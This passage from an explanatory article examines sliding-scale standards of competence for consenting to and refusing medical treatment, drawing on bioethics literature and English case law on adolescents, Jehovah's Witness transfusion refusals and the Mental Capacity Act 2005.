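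Culver and Gert would overrule the patient because his refusal is seriously irrational, and their definition of irrationality is meant to protect unusual values. A decision is irrational if its foreseeable results include harms such as death, pain or disability and the person has no adequate reason for accepting them. A reason is adequate if any significant group of competent people regards it as adequate. Like Drane's top tier, this definition protects a Jehovah's Witness but perhaps not someone whose reason is hers alone. *Mental competence and the question of beneficent intervention* rejects the arguments for overriding competent wishes, but leaves open whether competence requires more than understanding and appreciation.

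### Who defines harm

Saks took the worry about outcomes further. The sliding scale treats agreeing to a useful treatment as a minor decision and refusing it as a serious one. To apply the scale, someone has to decide which choice is the bad one, and Saks asks "who is to define harm?" The law of competence is meant to leave that judgement to the patient, so it defeats its own purpose if the assessor makes the judgement first and then restricts her freedom because of it.

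Saks considers a way to repair the scale. The assessor could call a decision serious if it might turn out either very well or very badly, and set a high standard for both accepting and refusing. This avoids the asymmetry, and the assessor no longer has to say which choice is right. Saks still rejects it, because the assessor would be deciding what is important in someone else's life.

She also answers the argument that every standard of competence balances freedom against well-being, so adjusting the balance for dangerous choices is nothing new. She agrees that the law rests on a value judgement, that people know their own interests best and care about them most. But this judgement applies to everyone in advance, whatever they choose. She thinks it makes no sense to trust people to judge what is good for them and then withdraw that trust when an assessor disagrees.

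This argument is strong for people who clearly have the abilities to decide, but weaker for people whose abilities are borderline. Someone's judgement about her interests deserves trust because she can understand and pursue them, and it deserves less trust as those abilities weaken. A defender of the scale can accept everything Saks says about ordinary adults and still ask how far to trust a very confused adult's judgement when her life is at stake.

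Her question about harm is also harder to answer in some cases than in others. The patient who dreads ECT agrees with his doctors that dying would be a disaster for him, so nobody is imposing an idea of harm that he doesn't share. But if a patient worn out by years of dialysis thinks death is better than carrying on, an assessor who raises the standard because the patient might die is treating as a harm something the patient no longer sees as one.

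Saks adds that if the required level of competence should vary, there is a case for lowering it when more is at stake. People care more about important decisions and have to live with the results. Telling a man that he may choose his ice cream but not where he lives hurts his self-respect more than the reverse would. Some American states let minors accept or refuse psychiatric treatment without any test of competence, she suggests, because the decision is so important. The importance of a decision therefore does not by itself show whether the standard should rise or fall with the stakes. Defenders of a standard that rises with risk also have to show that wrongly honouring a dangerous choice is worse than wrongly overriding it.

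A fixed standard can still protect some patients. Saks would require that patients understand what they are told and that their beliefs do not patently distort reality. She applies this standard to Mary Northern, a 72-year-old Tennessee woman with gangrene in both feet who refused an amputation that her doctors thought would save her life. Northern was lucid and articulate, but she believed that her feet were black from soot or dirt and would heal. A court found her incompetent in 1978, and Saks agrees. In her view, Northern could competently have disagreed with her doctors about whether she would die, but she could not competently deny that they believed she would. Saks reaches this verdict without raising the standard to account for the danger to Northern's life.

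Saks seems to have changed her mind later. Berens and Kim list her 1991 article among the few publications that support neither a higher threshold nor stronger evidence for riskier choices, but they count a 1999 publication of hers among those that support a higher threshold.

### Complexity or risk

Most people feel that a patient needs more ability to decide about brain surgery than about a headache pill. Wicclair attributed this to graver decisions often being more complex. If so, a standard that does not vary with risk is enough, because everybody agrees that a harder decision takes more ability.

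Many examples used to support sliding scales fit this explanation just as well. One, which Schöne-Seifert takes from a clinical paper, is the contrast between antibiotics and brain surgery that illustrated Drane's tiers. The surgery is more dangerous but also much harder to understand. Schöne-Seifert thinks the contrast is probably meant to be about danger, although the paper does not make this explicit.

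Saks found the same ambiguity in American law. Courts often say that making a will takes less capacity than making a contract, which could mean that the law requires better understanding when more is at stake. But judges usually give no reason for the rule. When they do, they mention that contracts are more complex, or that making one takes further skills, such as protecting one's interests in a negotiation. Saks also doubted that anyone could rank the two by importance, because a will may dispose of a vast estate that a family desperately needs, or of very little.

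Brock and Skene replied that a deadly choice can be simple, as Joe's is. High stakes can even make a decision easier. Mellgard and Gligorov suggest that the risks and benefits of removing an appendix may be easy to understand because the patient's life depends on it. They contrast this with choosing between two chemotherapies with similar side effects and little benefit, which are hard to compare even though refusing both would do no great harm.

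This reply shows that complexity cannot explain everything defenders of the scale want to explain. Berens and Kim note that even some critics of sliding scales reject complexity as an explanation.

But the reply does not show that risk should raise the standard. A critic can say that only complexity justifies requiring more ability, and that doctors who require more of Joe for any other reason are making a mistake. She then has to accept that someone with modest abilities may refuse a simple treatment and die, which is the result Buchanan and Brock designed their rule to prevent. She can avoid this only by letting doctors overrule seriously irrational refusals, as Culver and Gert do.

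Mellgard and Gligorov want assessors to adjust the threshold only for cognitive complexity, not for the danger of the choice, and to measure complexity by what the particular patient finds difficult. People with early Alzheimer's disease have trouble forming new memories but keep much of their old knowledge and many of their settled values. A decision about a newly diagnosed illness may therefore be too hard for them, but they may still be able to decide about the diabetes they have had for years, whether they want resuscitation, or who should be their surrogate. Someone could be competent to refuse resuscitation, which may lead to her death, but not competent to choose a drug for a minor new complaint.

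They call this a sliding scale, but it does not depend on risk. It is close to what supporters of a fixed standard have always accepted, except that it makes a decision's difficulty depend on the patient's own impairments, so the same decision may be simple for one person and hard for another.

The evidence does not clearly show whether assessors follow risk or complexity. Mellgard and Gligorov discuss a 2011 study by Scott Kim and colleagues in which people with Alzheimer's disease faced three decisions. Assessors judged 54.8% of them competent to appoint a surrogate, 37.7% competent to join a drug trial, and 3.8% competent to join a trial in which some participants would have sham surgery as a placebo. The surgical trial is the riskiest, but it is probably also the hardest to understand, because patients have to grasp that they might have an operation that is not meant to help them. The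 low figure could mean that few patients understood the trial, or that the assessors required more of them because it was dangerous. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare decisions that are equally complex but differ in risk.

A scale based on complexity can still produce an asymmetry. If Mellgard and Gligorov are right about values, a patient with dementia who has always wanted to stay alive no matter what might be competent to accept dialysis but not to refuse it. Another such patient, who has always dreaded living on a machine, might be competent to refuse dialysis and die but not to accept it.

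## Adolescents who may accept treatment but not refuse it, since 1991

While philosophers argued about whether anyone could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, English judges put adolescents in a position that looks similar. In England and Wales, if a person under 18 is able to decide for herself, her consent is enough for treatment to go ahead, but if she refuses, a court can authorise it anyway. *Overriding Adolescent Refusals of Treatment* (Skelton, Forsberg and Black, 2021) calls this the concurrent consents doctrine.

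The Family Law Reform Act 1969 makes a 16- or 17-year-old's consent to medical treatment as effective as an adult's. The rule for younger children comes from the *Gillick* case of 1985, in which a mother sought a veto over contraceptive treatment for her daughter. The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided against her and held that a child under 16 can consent once she has enough understanding and intelligence to understand fully what her doctors propose. Lawyers call such a child "Gillick competent". Lord Scarman, one of the judges, said that the parents' right to determine a child's treatment ends once she is competent, and some lawyers took him to mean that she could also refuse.

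### Re R and Re W

The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in Re R (1991). R was 15 and had a mental illness that came and went. One Pump Court's *Re R (A Minor) (Wardship; Consent to Treatment)*, by the barrister who represented her father, describes how she ran away from a children's home, attacked her parents and ended up in an adolescent psychiatric unit, where she agreed to take sedatives but refused antipsychotic drugs. The court held that it could authorise the drugs whether or not she was Gillick competent. On its interpretation, a competent child's parents can no longer veto treatment she wants, but they can still consent to treatment she refuses.

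R's case was a poor test of the principle because it is unclear whether she was competent. Her father's barrister describes her as Gillick competent, but the headnote to *Re R (A Minor)* (1992) in Medical Law Reports records that she could make a rational and informed decision only at some times.

Re W (1992) was a better test. W, a 16-year-old orphan with anorexia, wanted to stay in her residential unit and refused to move to a hospital that specialised in eating disorders. The Independent's *Court can order medical treatment for minor* (1992), which reports the case as Re J, records that the first judge thought W could make an informed decision but still authorised the treatment. During her appeal she got worse, until the illness threatened to damage her brain and reproductive organs permanently, and the Court of Appeal ordered the treatment.

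Lord Donaldson, the senior judge in both cases, reasoned that touching a patient without consent can be a crime or a civil wrong, and that one valid consent is enough to give the doctor a defence. The 1969 Act lets a 16-year-old give that consent, but does not stop her parents or a court from giving it too. Lord Donaldson accepted that, on this reasoning, parents could in law authorise an abortion that their 16-year-old daughter refused. He thought medical ethics made this very unlikely unless the abortion was truly in her best interests.

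In Re W, Lord Justice Balcombe said that a court should start with a strong inclination to follow the wishes of a 16- or 17-year-old, but could override a refusal that would probably lead to death or severe permanent injury. Risk was therefore an important reason for the court to use its power. None of the three judges rested the decision on a higher standard of competence for refusing, although Lord Donaldson observed that anorexia can destroy the ability to make an informed choice.

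### Blood transfusions, 2021 to 2024

For many years after these cases, courts almost always overrode such refusals, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When is a refusal by a 16 or 17 year old of treatment determinative?*. An NHS Trust v X (2021) was a wide-ranging attempt to change the law. X was a Jehovah's Witness, almost 16, with sickle cell disease. Courts had twice authorised urgent transfusions against her wishes, and her hospital trust now wanted an order to cover any she might need before she turned 18. Everyone accepted that she was competent, and her lawyers argued that she should therefore have an adult's right to refuse.

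Sir James Munby, sitting in the High Court, held that Re R and Re W were still good law and that only Parliament could change the law. He thought courts could override a competent child to secure her future autonomy as an adult. But he refused to make the long-running order, partly because each crisis should be decided on its own facts.

Munby also observed that courts do not assess capacity to consent and capacity to refuse separately. They ask whether the person can make a decision about the treatment, and he saw no reason to approach Gillick competence differently. On this view, X was as competent to refuse blood as to accept it, though she did not have the final say.

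In *Confirmation of the High Court's Power to Override a Child's Treatment Decision* (2021), Emma Cave notes that Munby thought a court could override a child's consent as well as her refusal when treatment endangers her life or health. Lord Donaldson had taken the same view in Re W. Cave doubts that the power extends to the consent of 16- and 17-year-olds, because the 1969 Act makes their consent as effective as an adult's. If Munby is right, a court can overrule an adolescent whether she accepts or refuses treatment, and the asymmetry exists only between adolescents and their parents. But the parents' power is the least secure part of the rule, because Munby did not decide whether parents can still override a competent refusal, and Lady Hale, a Supreme Court judge, had called the idea controversial in 2019.

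Later in 2021, the Court of Appeal heard the cases of E and F, two more Jehovah's Witnesses. E needed her appendix out and F had torn his spleen in a motorbike accident. As 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021) explains, neither was likely to need blood, but judges had authorised it in case they did. Their lawyers argued for a strong presumption in favour of a competent adolescent's decision, which a court could set aside only if the decision would probably cause serious harm or death. The Court of Appeal rejected this and told judges to weigh the preservation of life against personal autonomy and decide what was in the young person's best interests. It also warned that "risk" can mean either how likely an event is or how bad it would be. Both E and F faced a small chance of a terrible outcome, and the court upheld the orders.

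In April 2024, in *Re J (Blood Transfusion)*, Mr Justice Cobb weighed a similar risk and reached the opposite result. J, a Jehovah's Witness aged 17 years and 7 months, needed an operation on a blocked kidney and agreed to it, but not to a transfusion. His surgeon had done more than 190 similar procedures and could not remember ever having to give blood. J told the judge that he would feel "violated" if he woke to find he had been given blood. Cobb called the decision extremely finely balanced and refused the hospital's application, and the operation went well.

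Cobb let J's refusal prevail because he judged this to be in J's best interests, not simply because J was competent. He reached that judgment partly because he thought a life saved by an unwanted transfusion would be much less happy. He also noted that in six months he would have had no power over J's choice.

Other countries have similar rules. Skelton and colleagues cite legislation and a Supreme Court decision from Canada, Scottish legislation, a paper by Ireland's Law Reform Commission and a case from Western Australia. X's lawyers relied on the Canadian decision, AC v Manitoba (2009), but Munby found nothing in it that weakened the English rule. It is less clear how much force a court could authorise. In a 2015 case, Connecticut forced a teenager, Cassandra C, to have chemotherapy. Cave thinks an English court would struggle to justify detaining a competent adolescent for as long as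 Cassandra was held, because European human rights law allows the detention of people "of unsound mind", which would not describe a competent adolescent.

### Harris's charge of nonsense

The British philosopher John Harris attacked Re W in *Consent and end of life decisions* (2003). He took the judges to have relied on the idea that a child could be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it, and called that idea "palpable nonsense". He argued, as Culver and Gert had, that nobody can properly consent to a treatment without understanding what refusing it would mean.

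Harris's argument has the same gap as theirs because, as Lawlor objects, it does not separate how able a person is from how able she needs to be. It also does not address the Court of Appeal's reasoning. The first judge had found W able to make an informed decision, and the Court of Appeal overrode her refusal because other people could also permit the treatment.

Harris has a better argument against what the judges did. He thinks that a competent person must have the final say and that others should act in an incompetent person's best interests, with no position in between. In his view, adults who ask for a child's agreement but would not accept her refusal obtain her acquiescence rather than her consent. Asking her may be a good way to treat her, but he thinks it does not respect her autonomy. Donna Dickenson had complained in *Children's informed consent to treatment* (1994) that the power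 to give consent must include the power to withhold it.

English judges reject Harris's premise, since they hold that a minor can be competent and still not have the final say. Harris defends the premise by arguing that people make their lives their own by choosing, even when they choose badly. If so, it is hard to see why a judge's view of J's interests should have been able to override his refusal at 17, when nobody's view could at 18.

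### Manson's joint bank account

The British philosopher Neil Manson proposed in 2015 that the asymmetry comes from sharing a power and has nothing to do with competence, an idea he restates in *When is a choice not a choice?* (2017). Suppose Anna and Ben share a bank account, and either can authorise a payment but neither can block one. If Anna refuses a payment and Ben authorises it, the bank still pays. Anna's agreement is enough for a payment to go ahead but her refusal is not enough to stop it, although she is equally capable of making either decision.

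An adolescent, her parents and a court may each have the power to permit her treatment. Her consent is enough by itself, but if she refuses, her parents or a court can still permit the treatment. This closely fits Lord Donaldson's reasoning and shows that the law can treat consent and refusal differently without contradicting itself.

Manson's bank account model describes parents better than courts. If a court can also override an adolescent's consent, as Munby held, it has a veto that neither account holder has.

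The example of the account holders shows that a power can be shared, but not that it should be, since they presumably agreed to their arrangement and W did not agree to hers. Manson justifies sharing the power by appeal to what he calls transitional paternalism, the view that adolescents should gain adult powers in stages while other people keep a limited power to protect them. He thinks that because we already restrict adolescents for their own good where the harm is unlikely to kill them, we should not object to restricting them where serious harm is clear and imminent.

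Another way to protect adolescents would be to take dangerous decisions away from them, so that neither their consent nor their refusal was decisive. Manson prefers sharing the power to consent, because doctors can then at least act on an adolescent's agreement, which shows more respect for her as a decision-maker.

Skelton and colleagues point out that Manson's defence does not explain why more autonomy is better for an adolescent. They also doubt his comparison with everyday restrictions, because rules about smoking or seat belts probably exist to counter weakness of will or irrationality, which a religious refusal of blood need not involve. Seat belt rules also apply to adults, who may still refuse blood.

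Lawlor (2016), in *Ambiguities and Asymmetries in Consent and Refusal*, objects that the account does not remove the oddness. He imagines that Mrs Jones tells her daughter Lisa she can choose whether to pay her rent from their joint account, but intends to pay it herself if Lisa does not. Lisa therefore has no real choice. A doctor who asks for an adolescent's consent, knowing that treatment will go ahead regardless, seems to be deceiving her in the same way.

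Manson agrees that a sincere offer normally commits the person making it to respond to either answer. But he points out that the doctor's position differs from Mrs Jones's because somebody else has the power to overrule the refusal. He argues that when a third party also has a say, an offer can be genuine even if the person making it doesn't treat both answers alike.

Whether this reply works depends on what happens after a refusal. J's refusal forced his hospital to go to court and changed the result, so the doctor who asked for his consent was offering him a real choice, even though a judge might have overruled him. If courts always authorised the treatment, an adolescent's refusal would achieve little more than delay, and Lawlor would be right. English practice was close to that for much of the period after Re W. The offer is honest only if the judge is prepared to uphold a refusal and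 the doctor tells the patient that it may not be final.

### The case for a safety net

Faye Tucker, in *Developing Autonomy and Transitional Paternalism*, argues that sharing the power helps adolescents learn to govern themselves by involving them in important decisions they would otherwise have no part in. Skelton and colleagues reply that adolescents can take part in a decision without having the final say. They add that if an adolescent's will is too undeveloped for her refusal to count, it is hard to see why her consent should count.

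Skelton and colleagues start their own defence from what is good for adolescents. How well an adult's life goes depends largely on what she values. A young child's life goes well if she is happy and has things that are good for her whether or not she cares about them. Adolescents fall in between. On their view, one thing that is good for adolescents is "shielding", which means not having to bear full responsibility for acting on their own aims. Shielding is also useful because adolescents are often still trying out their values and may suffer serious consequences from acting on them.

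They apply this asymmetry only to standard treatments that are likely to work and that a patient would probably suffer severe harm or die without. An adolescent who accepts such a treatment gets practice in making decisions at little risk, so doctors can act on her consent. If she refuses, someone else should be able to overrule her. They also allow that the asymmetry may be reversed where consenting is the dangerous choice, as it might be with cosmetic surgery. In those cases, her consent should not always be final.

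This defence answers Manson's critics better than Manson does, because it explains why an adolescent should have some autonomy but not full autonomy. It is weakest for adolescents whose values are already settled. Cave describes a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness whose doctors were ordered by a court to give him a transfusion. At 18 he refused treatment and died. The order gave him three more years of life, but his refusal at 15 was not a passing enthusiasm from which he needed protection. E, F and J also don't fit the cases that Skelton and colleagues have in mind, since none of the three was likely to die without blood.

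Skelton and colleagues also accept that forced treatment may do so much harm that the adolescent should decide for herself. One of their examples is a girl with anorexia who would experience forced feeding as tyranny. W was close to this description, so there is some doubt whether the best defence of the rule justifies its most famous use, in her case.

### Authority without a difference in competence

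Manson disagrees with Skelton and colleagues about why adults may overrule adolescents, but neither account requires that refusing treatment take more ability than accepting it. Skelton and colleagues explicitly assume that the adolescent is competent to do both.

A higher standard of competence for refusing treatment does not explain the English rule. Under Buchanan and Brock's standard, Joe could gain the authority to refuse his operation by raising his ability from 50 to 70. An English adolescent cannot gain the final say by becoming more able. X did not have it, even though she was "mature and wise beyond her years". J would get it on his 18th birthday without becoming any more able, as long as he still met the ordinary standard for adults.

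X's lawyers had suggested that courts could refine the tests of competence and then treat the decision of any child who passed as final. Munby rejected this as a "will-o'-the-wisp". Cave thinks he dismissed it too quickly, because a fixed age threshold is bound to cause injustice on both sides of it. She objects to English law separating the authority to decide from competence, and so accepts that it does separate them.

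Cave also mentions a suggestion by the legal scholars Stephen Gilmore and Jonathan Herring that refusing all treatment may take more competence than consenting to one treatment. If so, the extra ability would be needed because the decision is harder, and supporters of a fixed standard already accept that harder decisions require more ability. The suggestion would not apply to X, who was not refusing all treatment, or to J, who agreed to the operation and to doctors collecting his own blood and returning it to him.

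Defenders of the rising-ability version therefore cannot use Re R and Re W as precedents, and critics cannot show that the cases are absurd by proving that anyone competent to accept treatment is competent to refuse it, and vice versa. Manson's model does not help with an adult like Joe either, because nobody shares his power to permit his treatment. A doctor who would act on Joe's consent but override his refusal must either find him incompetent to refuse or admit to overruling a competent man.

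## Adults in English law since 1992

In England and Wales, no relative, doctor or judge can override an adult's refusal of treatment if she has capacity, however unwise the refusal. (The main exception is psychiatric treatment for patients detained under mental health law.) A 17-year-old's refusal lacks this protection. A judge who thinks an adult's refusal will needlessly end her life can therefore step in only if the patient lacks capacity. In the 1990s the Court of Appeal twice said that a patient needs more capacity for a more serious decision. Parliament did not repeat the rule in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, and later rulings have rejected most ways of reading it into the Act.

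### Miss T's transfusion

The Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992) concerned a woman of about 20 whose parents were separated. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, her father rejected the faith, and Miss T had never formally joined it. In July 1992, when she was 34 weeks pregnant, she was in a road accident and then developed pneumonia. She was in severe pain, on oxygen and taking pethidine, a narcotic painkiller, when she told a nurse, without prompting, that she did not want a blood transfusion. She had just been alone with her mother. She repeated the refusal that night, after more time alone with her mother and shortly before a caesarean section. She asked a doctor whether he could use something else, such as sugar solutions. He said that he could, though they carried oxygen less well, and that caesareans did not often require blood. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had read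 or explained to her.

The baby was stillborn, and Miss T was soon on a ventilator. Her consultant would have given her blood at once if she had not refused it, so her father and her boyfriend went to court. Mr Justice Ward found that she had capacity when she refused, but that her refusal did not cover an emergency in which she might die without blood. The Court of Appeal upheld his ruling that doctors could lawfully give it.

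Lord Donaldson, the senior judge in Re R and Re W, used the appeal to give hospitals guidance. He said that his decisions about minors did not apply to adults, who have an absolute right to refuse treatment for good reasons, bad reasons or none. But a patient can exercise this right only if she has capacity, which pain, shock, exhaustion or drugs may temporarily reduce. He said doctors must therefore ask whether her capacity matched the gravity of her decision, because "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

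This is the rising-ability version of the sliding scale, but the judgment also contains traces of the other two. Lord Donaldson told doctors to give a refusal "very careful and detailed consideration", which is a demand for scrutiny, and said that judges should resolve doubts in favour of preserving life, which is a rule about evidence. Like the President's Commission ten years earlier, he did not separate these ideas. He gave no argument for the rule beyond saying that society has an interest in preserving life and that the patient's right prevails over it only if she is really exercising that right.

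It is also unclear whether, under Lord Donaldson's rule, someone could have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. "The gravity of the decision" could mean the whole choice between having blood and going without. But in his summary he asked whether a patient's capacity had fallen below the level needed for "a refusal of that importance", which ties the standard to the option she picks. He was advising only on refusals, and never said what capacity a patient would need to accept treatment.

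The order stood because Miss T's refusal did not cover the emergency, so the rule did not decide the case. Lord Donaldson thought there was ample evidence that she could not have made a binding decision anyway, but he based this on her pain, her medication, her confusion and her mother's influence. He did not suggest that she could have made a less serious decision in the same state.

### Miss MB's needle

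Lady Justice Butler-Sloss, who had sat with Lord Donaldson in *Re T*, repeated the rule in the Court of Appeal's *Re MB* (1997). Miss MB, aged about 23, was 40 weeks pregnant, and her baby was lying feet first. Her doctors put the risk to the baby from a vaginal birth at 50%, although the physical danger to Miss MB was small. She wanted a caesarean and signed the consent form more than once, but she had a phobia of needles. She eventually agreed to anaesthesia by mask, but when she was on the operating table on 18 February 1997, she saw the mask and pushed it away.

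A judge authorised the operation at 9.55 that night. The Court of Appeal heard her appeal from 11 p.m. until about 1 a.m. and dismissed it. In the morning she signed another form and cooperated fully, and her doctors delivered a healthy boy.

Butler-Sloss, giving the court's reasons later, wrote that the graver the consequences of a decision, the more competence a person needs to make it. A psychiatrist had testified that MB, in her panic, could think of nothing but the needle or the mask, and the court concluded that she was "incapable of making a decision at all". The rule again made no difference to the outcome, because she would have failed even the lowest standard.

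If the rule had affected the outcome, the court would have had to explain whose danger counted, and from which decision. It stressed that MB had refused only the needle, not the surgery. A needle prick is trivial, but refusing this one could have led to the baby's death. However, the court held that judges may not weigh an unborn child's interests against its mother's wishes. That left the harm to MB herself, who, according to the psychiatrist, would very probably suffer lasting psychological damage if the baby died or was born disabled. An assessor could call her decision minor or grave depending on how far ahead he considered its consequences.

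Re MB protected patients' freedom more than its sentence about graver consequences suggests. The court said that a competent woman may refuse a caesarean for any reason or none, even if she or the baby will die. It also questioned a 1996 case from Rochdale in which a woman in labour had said she would rather die than have another caesarean. Her obstetrician thought her fully competent, but the judge, who had very little time, found that anyone in labour who spoke as if she accepted her own death could not be weighing things properly. In effect, he treated the refusal as proof that she was incompetent. A standard of competence that rises with the danger makes this mistake easier, because it gives judges a respectable reason to demand more of the patients whose choices alarm them.

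### The Law Commission's second thoughts

While the judges were adopting the rule, the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, was drafting a statute on adults who lack capacity. Its *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1993) proposed that a person need only be able to follow the main facts when someone explains them "in broad terms and simple language". The Commission set this threshold low so that people could make as many of their own decisions as possible. It said its approach was consistent with the Court of Appeal's recent view that graver decisions require greater understanding.

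The idea that a broad understanding is always enough is hard to reconcile with the idea that a patient refusing blood needs a better one. *Risk and Capacity*, by Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, discusses the Commission's second consultation paper that year, on medical treatment. In it, the Commission said it had "some difficulty" with the idea of a greater capacity, as opposed to an ability to understand more information, or more significant information. On this view, a doctor faced with a dangerous refusal should tell the patient more, but the patient still needs to understand it only in broad terms.

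The Commission distinguished how much a person must understand from how well she must understand it. On its revised view, a grave decision may require her to understand more, but not to a higher standard, just as a longer exam can keep the same pass mark. The draft Bill in the Commission's final report of 1995 kept the "broad terms" test and had no rule about the gravity of the decision.

The Commission also considered requiring decisions to be rational, but rejected the idea. The example it gave in favour of the requirement was a gambler who understands the odds and bets because he enjoys the risk. If the likely result is disastrous, one might say that nobody with capacity would make such a choice. But the Commission concluded that, in practice, assessors could not judge whether someone's reasoning was rational without judging whether they agreed with the result. It wanted to preserve what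 it called the "right to be wrong".

### What the Act requires

The Law Commission's page on *Mental Incapacity* records that the Mental Capacity Act implemented its recommendations, although Parliament changed some of the wording. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate her choice. Mr Justice MacDonald explains, in a summary reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J*, that being unable to do any one of these is enough, but the impairment must cause the inability. The requirement to use or weigh information covers patients like MB, who understood why she needed the operation.

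Neither the Act nor the government's explanatory notes mention a standard that rises with risk. The Code of Practice, the official guidance on applying the Act, comes closest. It advises that a professional might need to help assess capacity when a decision has serious consequences, but this affects how carefully capacity is assessed rather than how much is required. It also advises that when the consequences could be grave, it is "even more important" that the person understands the relevant information. This could mean that the person must understand it better, or only that the assessor should check their understanding more carefully.

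The Act forbids treating a person as unable to decide "merely" because her decision is unwise. This rules out the reasoning in the Rochdale case, but does not by itself rule out a sliding scale. Shipsides and colleagues point out that the word "merely" allows the outcome to play some part in an assessment, as long as it doesn't settle the matter. Lord Donaldson had said something similar in Re T, where he allowed that a startling choice could tip the balance if there were already other reasons to doubt the patient's capacity.

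Some researchers assumed that the Act contained a risk-relative standard. Shipsides and colleagues cite a 2009 study of psychiatric inpatients in which Owen and others applied the Act's test but required more evidence of ability for riskier decisions. Owen and others took this to be similar to the English rule that graver decisions need more competence.

### Proof that does not rise with gravity

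The Law Commission had also allowed risk to affect findings of incapacity through the standard of proof. Some of the people it consulted wanted courts to apply the criminal standard before finding anyone incapable, because the consequences for that person could be drastic. Others wanted an intermediate standard of "clear and convincing" evidence. The Commission chose the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, because judges already applied it more strictly when the consequences were more serious. Shipsides and colleagues read this as support for a rising-evidence version of the risk-relative standard.

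Requiring stricter proof when a finding of incapacity would have drastic consequences differs from the rising-evidence version that philosophers defend, and it can even have the opposite effect. In court, whoever doubts Joe's capacity has to prove that he lacks it. A stricter standard would make incapacity harder to prove, so Joe would be more likely to keep his right to refuse treatment. The philosophers' version requires stronger evidence that Joe is competent before anyone honours his dangerous refusal, so he would be more likely to lose that right.

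The table uses invented figures to compare the possible rules when Joe refuses his operation. In one column the judge thinks Joe is 60% likely to be competent, and in the other 40%.

| Rule | Joe is 60% likely to be competent | Joe is 40% likely to be competent |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacity must be more likely than not | His refusal stands | A court can override it |
| Incapacity must be at least 75% likely, because the finding is drastic | His refusal stands | His refusal stands |
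| Competence must be at least 75% likely, because refusing is dangerous | A court can override it | A court can override it |

Only the rule in the top row survived. When Parliament passed the Act, judges were using a "heightened" or "flexible" civil standard in cases about deportation, sex offenders and antisocial behaviour. In Re B (2008), which concerned the removal of a child from its parents, all five judges in the House of Lords abandoned it. Lady Hale said that the standard in such cases was the "simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", and that serious consequences made no difference. She reasoned that care proceedings exist to protect children, not to punish anyone, and that the legal threshold protects both children and parents from unjustified interference. Lord Hoffmann went further and said that there was only one civil standard in any kind of case. A court may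 sometimes need to apply the criminal standard, but there is no standard between the two.

The reasoning in Re B, which was not a capacity case, applies readily to capacity. Capacity proceedings also protect people without punishing them, and the Act requires judges to decide questions of capacity on the balance of probabilities. The Court of Protection, which hears cases under the Act, has followed Re B repeatedly. In a 2020 case, a judge applied the balance of probabilities, "nothing more nothing less", even though he found the evidence delicately poised.

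American law kept an intermediate standard. In Addington v. Texas (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a state must have clear and convincing evidence before it commits someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely, because a mistake would hurt the person more than it would hurt the state. Many states require the same before a court appoints a guardian for an adult. These rules resemble the middle row of the table. The proof required rises with the severity of what the state wants to do to the person, not with the danger of the person's own choice.

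The English rule can let a patient die when her capacity is seriously in doubt. 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* describes a woman, C, who in 2015 refused dialysis that she might have needed for the rest of her life. Two psychiatrists who examined her for the hospital were sure that she lacked capacity. An independent expert disagreed, but Mr Justice MacDonald gave his report little weight because it had serious flaws. Her daughters thought she could decide for herself. The judge held that the hospital had not proved that she lacked capacity, so her refusal stood. He wrote that a choice that may prove fatal "is not of itself evidence of a lack of capacity".

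### Two investors

The Act's threshold and standard of proof are fixed, but Shipsides and colleagues argue that it takes account of risk indirectly, through the information a person has to understand. By law, this includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or another, or of not deciding.

They imagine two men, A and B, who are recovering from head injuries. Each wants to invest in a risky venture that might pay very well, A with a tiny part of his savings and B with nearly all of his. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each has £200,000, and that A wants to invest £2,000 and B £190,000.

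A needs to understand that he may lose £2,000 and be slightly poorer. B needs to understand that he may be left with £10,000, and to consider what care he will need, what it will cost and whether he could still pay for it. B has more to take in, and it is harder to keep in mind all at once. An assessor could therefore find that A has capacity and B does not, even if their abilities are identical and she applies the same threshold and standard of proof to both. This is close to Wicclair's view that graver decisions seem to need more ability because they are often more complex, and it fits the Law Commission's second paper.

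A patient, E, whose doctors recommend a low-risk treatment for a dangerous condition is in the same position as Joe. Whether he wants to accept or refuse, he has to understand what will probably happen with the treatment and without it. Both choices require the same information and the same ability, so he is competent to make both or neither. The Act therefore reaches the result that Culver and Gert wanted, without their general claim about the meaning of "competence".

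As Shipsides and colleagues acknowledge, the approach no longer tracks risk when a dangerous choice is easy to understand. Joe's choice is an example. If he can understand and weigh the few facts involved, English law lets him refuse treatment even if he may die as a result, and nothing in the Act makes the test harder because of that risk. Buchanan and Brock designed their rule to prevent this outcome. English law also forbids Culver and Gert's alternative, which is to overrule a competent patient whose refusal is seriously irrational.

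Another weakness concerns the list of relevant information. One assessor might accept that B has a broad understanding if he knows that he could lose almost everything and be unable to pay for his care, while another might question him about the price of nursing homes. An assessor alarmed by B's plan can make the test harder by adding to the list, without admitting that she has raised the standard. Shipsides and colleagues think that Saks's question, "who is to define harm?", does not apply to the Act because the test does not mention harm. But someone still has to decide which consequences are relevant, and a person's idea of harm is likely to affect that decision.

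### One question about one decision

A Local Authority v JB (2021), the first case in which the Supreme Court had to consider capacity under the Act, shows how much can depend on the list of things a person must understand. JB was a man with autism and impaired cognition who wanted a sexual relationship. The first judge found that he had capacity, using a list that covered what sex involves and its main risks to him. The Supreme Court held that he also had to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must in fact consent. The court added something to the list, concerning the danger to somebody else, without requiring a higher degree of understanding.

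Lord Stephens, who gave the judgment, referred to the passage in the Code of Practice about decisions with grave consequences. He did not turn it into a sliding scale, and the case widened what counts as a foreseeable consequence.

The Act also affects the asymmetry. In the case of X, Munby remarked that, when applying the Act, "the courts do not examine separately capacity to consent and capacity to refuse". This was an aside, because X was under 16 and the Act did not apply to her. But the remark follows from the Act's reference to deciding "one way or another", and Shipsides and colleagues find the same approach in JB. A judge who takes this approach cannot find Joe competent to accept his operation but not to refuse it.

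### The duty to investigate

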